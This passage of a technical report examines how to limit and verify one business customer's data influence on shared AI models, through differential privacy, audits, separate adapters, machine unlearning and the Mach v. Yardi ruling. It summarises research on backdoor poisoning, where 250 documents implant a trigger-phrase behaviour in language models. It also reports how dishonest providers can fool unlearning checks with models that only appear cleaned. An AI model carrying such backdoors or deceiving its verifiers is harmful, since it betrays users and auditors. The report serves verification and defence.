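With 100 customers, training had to stop after 11 rounds because it had used up the permitted δ, whereas training without privacy ran for 380 rounds. The protection was also weak, since ε = 8 allows one customer's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000. Even so, the model's 78% accuracy was much better than any customer could achieve alone with examples of only two digits. Geyer and colleagues suggest that several hundred hospitals could benefit in the same way.

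A stricter guarantee requires more noise. Suppose 300 customers all take part in each of 1,000 training steps, and the provider wants ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 in 100,000 per customer. The noise on each weight then needs a standard deviation about 220 times the most one customer can contribute. Even if all 300 customers pushed that weight in the same direction, their total would be only 300 times one customer's maximum. Noise partly cancels over many steps, so the model can still learn what nearly all the customers have in common, but little of what only a few of them know. With 3 million customers, the same noise would be less than one ten-thousandth of the largest possible total.

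Sampling would reduce the noise, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that when institutions train together, all of them usually take part in every round. They prefer to protect the individual patients or students in each institution's records. This approach suits a hospital but would not help the pump makers, because A's secret belongs to the company and may appear throughout its files.

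### Guarantees in use

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 770 English words. The training set had 13 trillion tokens, and each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences.

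A sequence is a very small unit for a promise between companies. A document of 2,000 tokens takes up at least two sequences, which makes ε = 4 under the simple rule. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each repeated sequence counts separately under the guarantee. If such a training set had included A's 400 documents of 2,000 tokens, they would have filled at least 782 sequences, and the bound for A would have been ε = 1,564. VaultGemma's guarantee was never meant to protect a company, and a provider should not cite a similar figure as if it offered that protection.

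VaultGemma also shows how much privacy can reduce a model's quality. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy. GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 6.0%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) had the two Gemma models write about scientific topics and checked their factual claims. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Part of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

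Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, protects a larger unit, because its training treats everything from one phone as a single contribution. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models, each trained on between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones. It states their guarantees in a different measure, ρ, with values from 0.2 to 2, which correspond to an ε of at most about 3.5 to 12.5 at a δ of one in a million. Xu and colleagues say that strong guarantees are difficult to achieve with a population as small as about a million phones, and few AI providers have that many business customers.

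The newer Gboard system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) is more accurate with smaller privacy budgets. Phones send encrypted data that only a fixed set of programs running in protected hardware can process. Outsiders can inspect a public log of those programs, so they can verify the privacy guarantee for the first time.

Differential privacy can also limit the slight influence a customer can have through usage statistics. Slides from a 2026 conference talk, published by USENIX, describe a Google system in which a language model sorts transcripts into categories and analysts see only clipped, noisy counts. The system uses ε = 1 per user to discover the categories. An AI provider could apply the same method per customer before its staff use the counts to decide what to train next.

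*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way for companies to fine-tune models privately on their own data, using the software library behind VaultGemma. It aims to stop people from extracting the fine-tuning dataset from the finished model. None of these systems guarantees a small ε for all of one business customer's data when that data helps train a model that other businesses use.

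### What an audit can add

The theorem's upper limit on A's influence holds only if the program does what the theorem assumes. *UniAud* (2025) notes that a flaw in the sampling, the clipping or the noise can make the real risk higher than the stated one. An auditor tries to detect planted data and uses the success rate to calculate a lower limit on ε.

Audits used to require hundreds of training runs, but the method of Steinke and colleagues needs only one. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After the provider trains the model, the auditor guesses which canaries went in, usually by picking those that the model predicts best, and can skip the uncertain ones. If δ is negligible, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 62% for ε = 0.5.

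Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses. If the claim of ε = 0.5 is true, the chance of getting 142 or more right is less than 5%. Getting 150 right therefore refutes the claim at 95% confidence and shows that ε is at least about 0.68. An auditor who gets 110 right learns almost nothing about the claim, because the true ε might be zero, or it might be 5 and the auditor guessed poorly.

In their own test, Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a theoretical limit of ε ≤ 4 and established that ε was at least 1.8. If the code is right, the true value lies between 1.8 and 4. A result above 4 would have exposed an error in the code or the mathematics, but no audit result could have confirmed the limit of 4.

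That test also gave the auditor generous access. A white-box auditor sees the weights and gradients throughout training and can insert specially designed gradients, while a black-box auditor can only add documents and examine the finished model (*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, 2025). One-run audits also lose power as the number of planted examples grows, according to *UniAud*. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) avoids planting examples by comparing data known to be in training with data known to be outside it. Because coin tosses don't decide which data is included, the two groups may differ in other ways, and the auditor has to correct for that.

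For a customer-level guarantee, the auditor should plant many whole invented customers, each with a realistic set of files. Ten correct guesses out of ten show only that ε is at least 1.05. Refuting a claim of ε = 5 would take 447 correct guesses in a row. A provider with 300 real customers could hardly add that many invented ones without changing its product, so its guarantee rests mainly on the theorem, a careful reading of the code, and evidence that this code ran.

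### The argument that A's share is too small

A small share of the training data does not guarantee a small influence on a language model. If customer A's files made up a millionth of the figures in an average, their influence would be roughly a millionth, because each figure counts in proportion to its share. A language model is not an average, so A's small share is not enough to show that a provider can do without limits on A's influence.

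Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a small number of documents could implant a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. They found that 250 documents were enough at every size, even though these were a smaller share of the larger models' training data and made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Using 100 documents did not implant the behaviour.

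Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A's 400 reports contain 800,000, so their number and length don't rule out an effect on the model. Tests on ordinary questions would not have revealed the implanted behaviour. Likewise, A's reports might affect only answers about seals and leave the model's general scores unchanged.

Souly and colleagues wrote their documents to teach one behaviour repeatedly, while a customer's files cover many subjects and usually repeat little. Their experiment therefore does not show that A's reports influenced B's answer. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened an implanted behaviour, and the membership tests showed that models usually retain only a faint trace of a document they have read once. A small share of the training data makes a large influence less likely, but a provider cannot cite that share as a limit on influence.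 By contrast, under a customer-level guarantee of ε = 0.5, even 250 documents from one customer, written to implant a behaviour, could make it at most 1.65 times as likely, plus δ.

### A separate model for each customer

If the provider trains B's adapter only on B's data, A's data has no influence through that training, so the provider doesn't have to clip or add noise. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that institutions that train alone need noise only when they start to share what they have learned.

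The evidence is also much simpler. The auditor has to check one customer's dataset instead of everyone's, and the zero-knowledge proofs for adapter training are already practical at this size. Three things can still let A's data in:

- The shared model underneath the adapter may have learned from A. The provider can avoid this by using a model that it finished before A became a customer, or one trained only on public data.
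- The provider may choose settings, such as the learning rate or the number of steps, by testing what works best across all its customers. Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of tuning has a privacy cost of its own. The provider should choose B's settings on B's data or on public data.
- The system may load the wrong adapter, which only checks on the running system can rule out.

B loses everything the other customers could have taught the model. In Geyer and colleagues' experiment that loss was severe, because customers who had seen two digits could not recognise the other eight. The loss can also be small. Liu and colleagues note that institutions often have enough data to train a reasonable model alone, and that a shared model sometimes does worse when the institutions' data differ a lot. A provider can measure the loss by comparing a shared adapter with separate ones, using a few customers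 who agree to the test.

Some products fall between separate and fully shared training. In one method that Liu and colleagues studied, each institution keeps its own model, but training pulls all the models towards their average. This often performed better than either alternative. It would not give B a bound of zero, though, because A's data affects the average and the average affects B's model. An auditor who hears that every customer has "its own model" should ask whether the models share anything during training.

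The same caution applies to products that promise separate servers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere runs models for one customer at a time on protected hardware, so that Cohere cannot read the customer's data. This separates customers while the system is answering, but it does not show what the model learned before it reached the server. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models to control their data. If B runs an open model on its own machines and fine-tunes it only on its own files, B still needs to know what the original developer trained it on. If the developer published the weights before A first uploaded its drawings, the drawings cannot have influenced them.

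## Removing a customer's data and checking the removal

A provider can limit a customer's influence by design only if it acts before training. Suppose the pump makers' provider did not, and its records show that it trained the April model on A's 400 reports. A now demands that the reports have no further effect. Training has already changed the model's weights, so deleting the files from storage is not enough. The provider needs machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on A's reports.

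Removal is judged against the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the reports. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) sorts removal methods by how strongly they guarantee that the result matches this baseline. An exact method gives the same distribution of models as retraining would. A certified method may deviate from that distribution, but a proof limits the deviation with an ε and a δ, as in differential privacy. A heuristic method changes the model in a way that should help, but has no such proof.

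### Two retrained models also differ from each other

Few providers build the baseline, since most removal methods exist to avoid that expense. Yang and Yeung built it in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026). They taught two sets of made-up facts to small open language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, then repeated the training from the original models without the set they wanted to remove.

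Baselines that differed only in the randomness of training gave different probabilities to the same facts. For about one fact in ten, the probability differed by a factor of more than 2.5, and in the least stable family of models that factor was about 18. An auditor therefore can't require a cleaned model to match one baseline exactly. It is fairer to train several baselines and check whether the cleaned model differs from them by more than they differ from one another.

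### Retraining one shard in twenty

Retraining without A's reports is the simplest exact method, as long as the provider also leaves out everything it derived from them, such as summaries and exercises. It also takes the most computation. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes SISA, an exact method that takes less computation. It splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each.

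Suppose the provider uses 20 shards and puts all of A's reports in shard 7. The 20 models answer B together, for example by voting on each word. When A leaves, the provider retrains model 7 without A's reports and keeps the other 19, which takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining. It can reduce this further by training each model on its shard one slice at a time and keeping a copy of the model after each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before A's reports were added.

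The saving depends on keeping each customer's data in one shard. If the provider scattered A's 400 reports over the shards at random, every shard would almost certainly contain some of them, and all 20 models would need retraining. The saving also shrinks as more customers leave. If ten customers in randomly chosen shards leave in the same month, the provider has to retrain about eight of the 20 models.

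Majority voting can also let an auditor prove, without retraining any models, that A's reports had no effect on a particular answer given to B. A's reports can have changed only one of the 20 votes on each word, so if the winning word led by three votes or more at every step, the answer would have been the same without them. Few other methods can prove this about a single answer. The auditor still needs records showing that the provider kept A's data out of the other 19 shards.

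The drawback is lower quality, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The provider also has to run 20 models for every answer, which takes a lot of computation with large language models. A provider that trained a separate adapter for each customer can simply delete customer A's adapter. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes an intermediate approach, in which the model keeps what it learned about individual records in a memory bank and the provider can delete entries from it. The evidence that this deletion works comes from membership tests rather than a proof.

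### Removal with a certificate

Certified methods adjust the existing model and then add random noise to hide whatever the adjustment missed. In the example of the ten numbers, removing the 20 lowers the mean from 11 to 10, which is the retrained baseline. The influence formula estimated 10.1, an error of 0.1.

Suppose the provider can prove that its estimate is never off by more than 0.1, and it adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.2 to the 10.1 before publishing. Any published value is then at most e^(0.1/0.2) = e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as it would have been if the provider had retrained and added the same noise. This gives a certificate with ε = 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.28.

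The provider could also have skipped the adjustment, left the mean at 11 and added noise with a scale of 2. The ε would still be 0.5, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8, making the published figure nearly useless. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) notes that enough noise can certify any training algorithm, so it also requires the resulting model to lie close to the best model for the remaining data. An auditor who receives a certificate should ask how well the certified model works.

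It is harder to prove that the estimate is never off by more than a stated amount. Most proofs assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods that avoid this assumption. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, these mainly use noisy fine-tuning, in which the provider continues training on the remaining data while adding noise, until A's contribution is provably hard to detect. In another method, rewind-to-delete, the provider goes back to a copy of the model saved early in training, continues training without A's data and adds noise at the end. As with differential privacy, A should ask for an ε that covers everything it supplied, not just a single report.

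A sound proof applies to exact arithmetic, but the provider releases a result that software has rounded. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difference between the exact and rounded results can grow over a long series of deletions. In the example, the nine remaining numbers add up to 90. Suppose that after many deletions, rounding has changed the provider's stored total to 90.18. The provider divides by nine and gets 10.02. A check against the stored total finds no error, because 9 × 10.02 is 90.18, but the true total gives an average of 10, so the answer is off by 0.02.

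Zhao and colleagues' check puts an upper bound on that distance without computing the retrained answer. It multiplies the true shortfall, 90 − 90.18 = −0.18, by an approximate inverse of nine, say 0.11, which gives −0.0198. Because 0.11 × 9 is 0.99 and not 1, it then divides 0.0198 by 0.99 to get a bound of 0.02. In their experiments, this check stopped the false approvals that came from checking only the stored figures.

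They maintained it over long series of deletions for a final layer placed on top of a 3-billion-parameter language model whose other weights stayed fixed. If A's reports had helped train those fixed weights, even a perfect certificate for the final layer would not cover that influence.

### Methods without a guarantee

For large language models, most published removal methods are heuristic. The best known is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the data to be removed. If that data includes the sentence "The seal failed at 214 °C", gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model predicts the sentence less accurately. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on other text to preserve the rest of what the model has learned.

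The aim should be a model that predicts the sentence no better and no worse than one that never saw it, but gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and a related method pushed the removed facts far below the baseline. Methods that steered the model back towards its behaviour before it learned the facts ended up about twice as close to the baseline. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe a model that overshot. Asked about an invented author whose details it was supposed to forget, it wrote "Literature" 200 times, and anyone who sees such an answer can guess that someone asked for the data to be removed.

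Other methods remove too little, and a careless test can miss what remains. Yang and Yeung first compared models with the baseline on the same wordings used in training and removal. Models that looked adequate on this test still gave the facts about 17 times the probability they should have had when the question was reworded. A model could fail to complete "The seal failed at" and still give B the right temperature when B asks how hot the compound can get. Of the models produced by methods that train directly against the text to be removed, 77% to 87% failed a test on new wordings.

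That test compares the removed facts with similar facts that the model never learned, and it is meaningless if it uses too few of them. With four removed facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to order the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Correcting for 20 candidate models requires a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. The test therefore could not exclude any model, however much of the removed data it retained, and it excluded none of 820. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 0.0002, and the test excluded 498. Adding comparison facts took almost no work because the model doesn't have to be trained on them.

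Passing the larger test was still weak evidence of removal, because only 28% of the models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as two retrained models are to each other.

### The audit of July 2026

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested removal methods by trying to identify the removed data from the finished model. For the certified methods, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and set aside 4,500 training images in six batches. In each run, they picked three of the six batches at random, trained on those three and the training images they had not set aside, and then removed the three batches. The auditor then guessed from the final model which three they had removed.

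There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so after perfect removal the auditor would guess right one time in 20. If the method satisfies ε = 0.5, the auditor can be right at most 12.5% of the time. A higher success rate over many runs shows that the true ε is larger and gives a lower bound on it. Each test used 100 such runs, after 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible choices.

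For the heuristic methods, the auditor guessed about 4,500 single images instead of six batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested these methods on a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and removed the lines of certain roles. The table gives some of the lower bounds on ε. For its CIFAR-100 results, the images to be removed were chosen at random.

| Method | Guarantee for neural networks | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
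|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with clipping | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Update using the Hessian | No, only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the remaining data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, also had very small bounds, while those of the heuristic methods often exceeded 50 or 60 on the images. The Hessian method did worst. Its proof requires a convex loss, and the software does not warn a provider who applies it to a neural network.

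A bound of 80 covers all 4,500 images together, so it is less alarming than the 35-digit value of e^80 makes it seem. By the paper's formula, it corresponds to getting roughly two-thirds of 3,000 guesses right. That is far from removal, though nowhere near enough to read the images out of the model.

The low figures are much harder to interpret. As in the privacy audits this method builds on, a result near zero means only that this auditor found nothing. With six batches and 100 runs, the formula could not have given a bound above about 3.2 even if the auditor had guessed every batch correctly. The auditor used larger batches for the certified methods because single images would have left too faint a trace, but this choice explains part of the contrast between the groups.

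Other results suggest that the audit misses a lot. Noisy fine-tuning scored about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened its guarantee to ε = 100,000, which rules out almost nothing. Either the method removes data far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit can't detect what remains. On simple convex problems, where the auditor has the best chance, the lower bound was about 2.5 in one test with a guarantee of ε = 10, and 2.3 in the other with a guarantee of ε = 100. Gradient ascent had a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare and 79.5 on the images, so a provider that tested it only on Shakespeare would have reported an almost perfect result.

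The audit also tests a removal procedure, not the provider's finished model. It needs hundreds of rounds of training and removal, which nobody could afford for a commercial language model. A provider can run the audit on small models to find out which removal methods fail, but it then has to show that it used a method that passed, with the same settings, on the commercial model.

### Checks that rely on the provider's answers

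The discussion so far has assumed an honest provider that is unsure whether the removal worked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification, considers a dishonest provider that controls the whole training pipeline. Such a provider can alter the data, the logs and the update steps, or fine-tune the final model to pass the expected checks.

According to Tiwary and colleagues, Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a provider can forge a training history by reordering data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) divided the existing checks into two types and found ways for a dishonest provider to pass both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

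In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how often checks that use only a model's answers fail to detect that data was not removed. They tested image classifiers that answered as though the data had been removed, although their internal representations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer, still came from the original training. The three checks used accuracy, membership inference, and the difference between answers before and after the supposed removal. On average, they accepted 97.0% of the deceptive responses when the removal request covered a whole category of images and 97.7% when it covered individual images.

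The three checks compute different statistics, but they all rely on answers that the audited provider controls. A better statistic would not help, because the provider would still supply its inputs. Yang and Yeung saw the same problem in language models, where a model they had doctored passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

Zhou and colleagues therefore check the model's internal representations. Their verifier runs the original and the cleaned model on the images to be removed and measures, for example, how far each image's representation has moved and whether it still has the same neighbours. It takes the same measurements for similar images that should have stayed in, because any further training shifts representations a little. The verifier accepts the removal only if at least two of four measures changed more for the removed images than chance would explain. It rejected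 99.5% of the deceptive submissions when the request was to remove a category and 99.8% when it was to remove individual images.

The check made more mistakes in other situations. It wrongly rejected about 4% of models that the team had retrained without the individual images. When a provider had removed only three-quarters of the data, the check still accepted the removal as complete for 84% of requests to remove categories and 65% of requests to remove individual images. A's request resembles the second kind, so a provider that removed only 300 of A's 400 reports might well pass.

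The method also has conditions that would be hard to meet in a real dispute. Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers and left language models to future work. They assume that the test environment reports the representations faithfully, so the auditor has to control that environment or obtain remote attestation for it. The provider must keep the original model for comparison, and the auditor needs separate evidence that the model under test is the one that answers B. Handing the job to an independent body means trusting that body instead. In *TrustErase* (2026), a verification authority does the initial training and issues the secrets that later checks depend on, so everyone must trust it from the start.

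### Evidence that the provider computes

In November 2026, Tiwary and colleagues compared eleven removal methods for language models. They tested whether each method made the model forget the requested data, preserved its other abilities, resisted membership tests and left evidence that the provider could show to the customer. No method met all four criteria. Three failed only to preserve the model's other abilities, and one failed only to resist membership tests. Plain gradient ascent did not fully satisfy any of the criteria.

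They call the last property auditability and define it by a number the provider calculates. Suppose the original model gave "214" a probability of 60% after "The seal failed at", and the cleaned model gives it 3%. The gap is the natural logarithm of 60/3, or about 3.0. For a word in a sentence that should stay in the model, the probability might fall from 60% to 58%, a gap of 0.03. The provider averages the gaps over each text and calculates how often a removed text has a larger average gap than a retained one. If it always does, auditability is perfect.

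Meeting this definition shows that the provider did something to A's data in particular, which is more than most customers receive today. It does not show that the model now behaves like the baseline, because gradient ascent that badly overshoots would also produce a very large gap. Only the provider holds both models, so A has to trust the number it reports. Tiwary and colleagues also choose, for each method, whichever of four statistics best separates the two groups.

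The gap also conflicts with resistance to membership tests, because whatever lets the provider identify the removed data may let others identify it too. Tiwary and colleagues resolve the conflict by widening the gap inside the cleaned model and then hiding it from users. The original model drafts each answer, the cleaned model helps decide whether the draft contains anything it should not, and the system redrafts if it does. This improved the average forgetting score on both of their main benchmarks.

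With a filter of this kind, however, the model trained on A's reports would still be writing B's answers, so the filter can support a claim of non-reproduction but not one of non-use. It may also block too much when customers work in the same field. On a benchmark of news texts, where the removed and retained articles share names and themes, the model's average score on the material it should have kept fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

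Tiwary and colleagues add that even retraining from scratch does not prove to an outsider that the data was removed. Neither a retrained model nor one with a good filter will output the temperature at which A's seal failed. They differ in how the provider produced them, which an auditor cannot learn by questioning them. A provider that has retrained should therefore let an auditor search the training log, with its dated fingerprints, for A's text.

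### Whether the removed knowledge comes back

Some removal methods only hide knowledge, and later changes to the model, even ordinary compression, can uncover it. Suppose removal moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. Storing the weight with 4 bits allows only 16 possible values, and if these are 0.1 apart, the old and new weights both round to 0.4. If the same happens to every weight that removal changed, the compressed model is identical to one from which nothing was removed. With 8 bits, the values are about 16 times closer together, so the two weights stay different.

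*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7b, an open language model. Compressing to 8 bits gave results close to the uncompressed model's. Compressing to 4 bits did the most damage, because methods meant to preserve the model's other abilities change the weights only slightly. Gradient ascent survived compression, but it also badly harmed the rest of the model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also describes low-bit compression as able to bring back behaviour close to the original.

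Newer methods resist compression better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a measure of word-for-word memory of removed books hardly changed at 4 bits, but the same measure for news text rose from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100. Compression is therefore not a reason to dismiss every heuristic method, but the auditor must test the compressed model if B uses it.

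Further training can also revive removed knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained cleaned models on the removed data again, and those cleaned by gradient ascent and similar methods quickly recovered it. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a retrained model. An auditor can test for this by training the cleaned model and a baseline on a small part of A's reports. If the cleaned model learns the remaining reports faster than the baseline, the removal was incomplete.

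Later training can bring back removed facts even when the new data does not come from A. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that removed facts returned after training on harmless examples with the same sentence format but different names. Examples with the same names in a different format did not bring them back. An earlier benchmark paper had concluded that sharing a topic with the removed facts matters most, so the cause is still in dispute.

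Either way, the pump makers are vulnerable because their engineers write test reports on the same topic and in much the same form. If the provider removes A's reports with a heuristic method and then fine-tunes the model on another pump maker's reports, the model might regain A's figures without anyone using A's files again. A provider that relies on a heuristic method should repeat its tests after every later round of training, whereas a model retrained without A's reports has nothing from them to recover.

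### What removal cannot reach

All of these definitions compare one model with its baseline. B's September answer is already in B's files, and perhaps in the provider's logs, and cleaning the model in October does not change it. If B's designer used the answer to choose a seal, order the parts and file a patent, the removal does not undo those decisions. The removal is also not evidence of whether the removed data influenced them, because the data could have had any degree of influence in September even if the model is clean in October.

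The customer's data may also have influenced other models through the old one. If the April model wrote training exercises for the June model, the provider must also remove the data's influence from the June model and from any adapter or later version it built on either model. The provider can't do this for a model that another company trained on the April model's answers. It must delete saved notes and cached answers separately.

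Removing data can itself reveal information about that data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that compare a model before and after removal to infer or reconstruct what was deleted. B may hold answers from both versions. If the assistant answered a question about seals well in September and badly in October, B can infer something about the deleted data.

Finally, removal can destroy evidence. If the provider overwrites the April model, nobody can rerun B's question on it, test it for A's canaries or compare its representations with those of the cleaned model. Before the removal, A and the provider should agree on who keeps a sealed copy of the old model, for how long and for what purpose. The provider should stop using that model for anything else.

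## How a court decided the question in Mach v. Yardi

A dispute between customer A and its provider may end in court. In October 2025 a California judge decided a case of this kind, *Mach v. Yardi*, without a trial, largely because Yardi had handed over its source code.

Yardi Systems sells software to landlords, including Revenue IQ (formerly RENTmaximizer), which recommends what rent to ask for an apartment. In this case A and B are competing landlords who both use the program, and the question is whether A's confidential rents affected the rents the program recommended to B.

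Two renters, Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney, sued Yardi and several property companies in February 2024, alleging price fixing under the Cartwright Act, California's antitrust law. Their complaint described a "give to get" deal, in which landlords gave Yardi confidential rents and occupancy figures, knowing Yardi would use them to calculate rents for competitors. Judge Michael Markman let the case proceed at first, because a judge takes the allegations as true at that stage.

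### One question first

Antitrust cases can take years, partly because the two sides argue about markets and damages. In Mach v. Yardi, they agreed in October 2024 to limit the first phase of discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over evidence, to whether and how Yardi's programs used customers' pricing data to "inform, train, or otherwise calculate" recommendations for other customers. This wording covers both training and the running program.

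Yardi gave the renters the source code, the program text that programmers write, and experts examined it. Yardi then asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about any fact that matters. Judge Markman granted the request on 6 October 2025. His order is attached to Debevoise & Plimpton's *[Proposed] Final Judgment*, a document Yardi's lawyers drafted for him to sign. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, this was the first case about price fixing by algorithm to be decided at that stage. Koenig (2025), in *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit*, reports that Yardi's lawyers call it the first case in which an examination of the code itself defeated such claims.

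The rules of summary judgment determined how much Yardi had to prove. A defendant must first produce evidence that a necessary part of the claim is missing. The plaintiff must then produce evidence in response, and the judge draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour. In a case about a secret agreement, the plaintiff's evidence must also tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Yardi therefore had to present enough evidence that the renters, who had the code, needed to show where data had crossed between landlords, but it did not have to prove beyond doubt that none had.

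### What the code showed

An expert can check such a program by starting at the line that produces B's recommended rent and listing every value the line depends on. The expert then traces each value back until every path ends in stored data. If every database query on those paths returns only B's own records, nothing A types into the program can change B's price.

Judge Markman found that Revenue IQ "is not capable of using" data from one landlord to generate recommendations for another. The code did not fetch rents from other Yardi customers. Landlords, not the code, chose which buildings to compare with their own, typically three to five for each type of apartment. The judge also noted that even Yardi's marketing, in which the company boasted of raising rents, did not suggest that it shared customers' data.

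For the figures that landlords entered, this comes close to a proof of noninterference. It covers every rent A could have entered, whereas 300 probes that found no leak would still have been compatible with a leak rate of about 1%. The renters' access to the code made the evidence stronger, because they had a strong incentive to find a path from A's entries to B's price and instead argued about other routes.

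Code review depends on the expert having the complete code that ran during the years in dispute, including programs that fill the tables the main program uses. Judge Markman did not discuss how anyone had checked this, and the renters do not appear to have challenged it.

### Two routes that remained

The first remaining route was an optional feature that predicts how many apartments in a building will be available in 30 days. It multiplies the building's own figures by nationwide coefficients, which Yardi computes from aggregated data to adjust for the seasons. Judge Markman wrote that the underlying trends include many kinds of data, price among them. He did not say which landlords' records went into the coefficients.

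The second route was by telephone. Yardi's agents called landlords, pretended to be looking for an apartment and wrote down the rents. They were instructed not to reveal that they worked for Yardi or were preparing a survey. The rents went into databases that Revenue IQ could use when B compared its building with others. If A's leasing office quoted $2,600 to one of these callers, and B had chosen A's building for comparison, the quote could affect the rent the program recommended to B.

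Neither route changed the result, because price fixing requires an agreement. The renters alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Yardi as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. Cross (2026) explains in *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk* that they also had to show a "rim", an agreement among the landlords themselves. Judge Markman found only separate software licences. A landlord who is deceived into quoting a rent has not agreed to share it, and the judge thought the calls looked like the opposite of "give to get".

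The renters then argued that the landlords had conspired simply by adopting the same pricing program, whatever data it used. Judge Markman rejected this too, because adopting common software is not in itself an antitrust violation and exchanging information is not automatically illegal. He added that if he was wrong about the law, the renters would probably have to prove market power across all rental housing in California, which he thought would be exceptionally difficult.

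Yardi (2025) announced that it had "conclusively proven" that the program cannot use any client's confidential pricing information to recommend prices to another client. Judge Markman used similar words in places, but his conclusion covers only sensitive information that Yardi obtained by agreement. The difference matters for the telephone calls because he accepted that a rent quoted to a caller can be both public and commercially sensitive.

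### The same evidence under stricter claims

If Yardi had promised landlord A that A's data did not shape the recommendations given to landlord B, the two remaining routes would matter a great deal. How much they mattered would depend on which of the five meanings the promise had.

Assume first that customers' records went into the coefficients. Suppose that 40 leases at B's building are about to end and that the January coefficient is 0.50, the average share of such apartments that became available across 2,000 buildings. The program predicts 20 free apartments. If A owns one of the 2,000 buildings, and its share was 0.90, removing that building from the average lowers the prediction by only 0.008 of an apartment. If A owns 400 of them, each with a share of 0.90, the other 1,600 average 0.40, and removing A's buildings lowers the prediction to 16. That could change B's rent, even though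 B never sees a figure from A.

The telephone calls can have a larger effect with much less data. If the program averages the rents of four comparison buildings, and the other three rents average $2,200, A's quote of $2,600 raises the average to $2,300. These formulas are simplified, but they show why a national average and a choice of three to five buildings need separate treatment.

| Claim about A's data | Coefficients, if A's records went into them | Rents A quoted to callers, if B chose A's building |
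|---|---|---|
| Non-use | False | False |
| Non-reproduction | True | False if B sees the quoted rent |
| No leave-out effect | False, but often too small to notice | Usually false |
| Noninterference | False | False |
| Bounded influence | True if Yardi limits each owner's total share | True only with a loose limit |

The second column depends on what counts as A's data. If the promise covers only what A entered into its Yardi account, the telephone calls fall outside it and every claim holds for that route. If it covers A's rents however Yardi learned them, only a weak claim holds. Yardi could also argue that anyone, including B, can get an asking rent by calling. That would be a good answer to a complaint about secrecy, but it would not show that A's rent had no influence.

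### Gibson and Duffy

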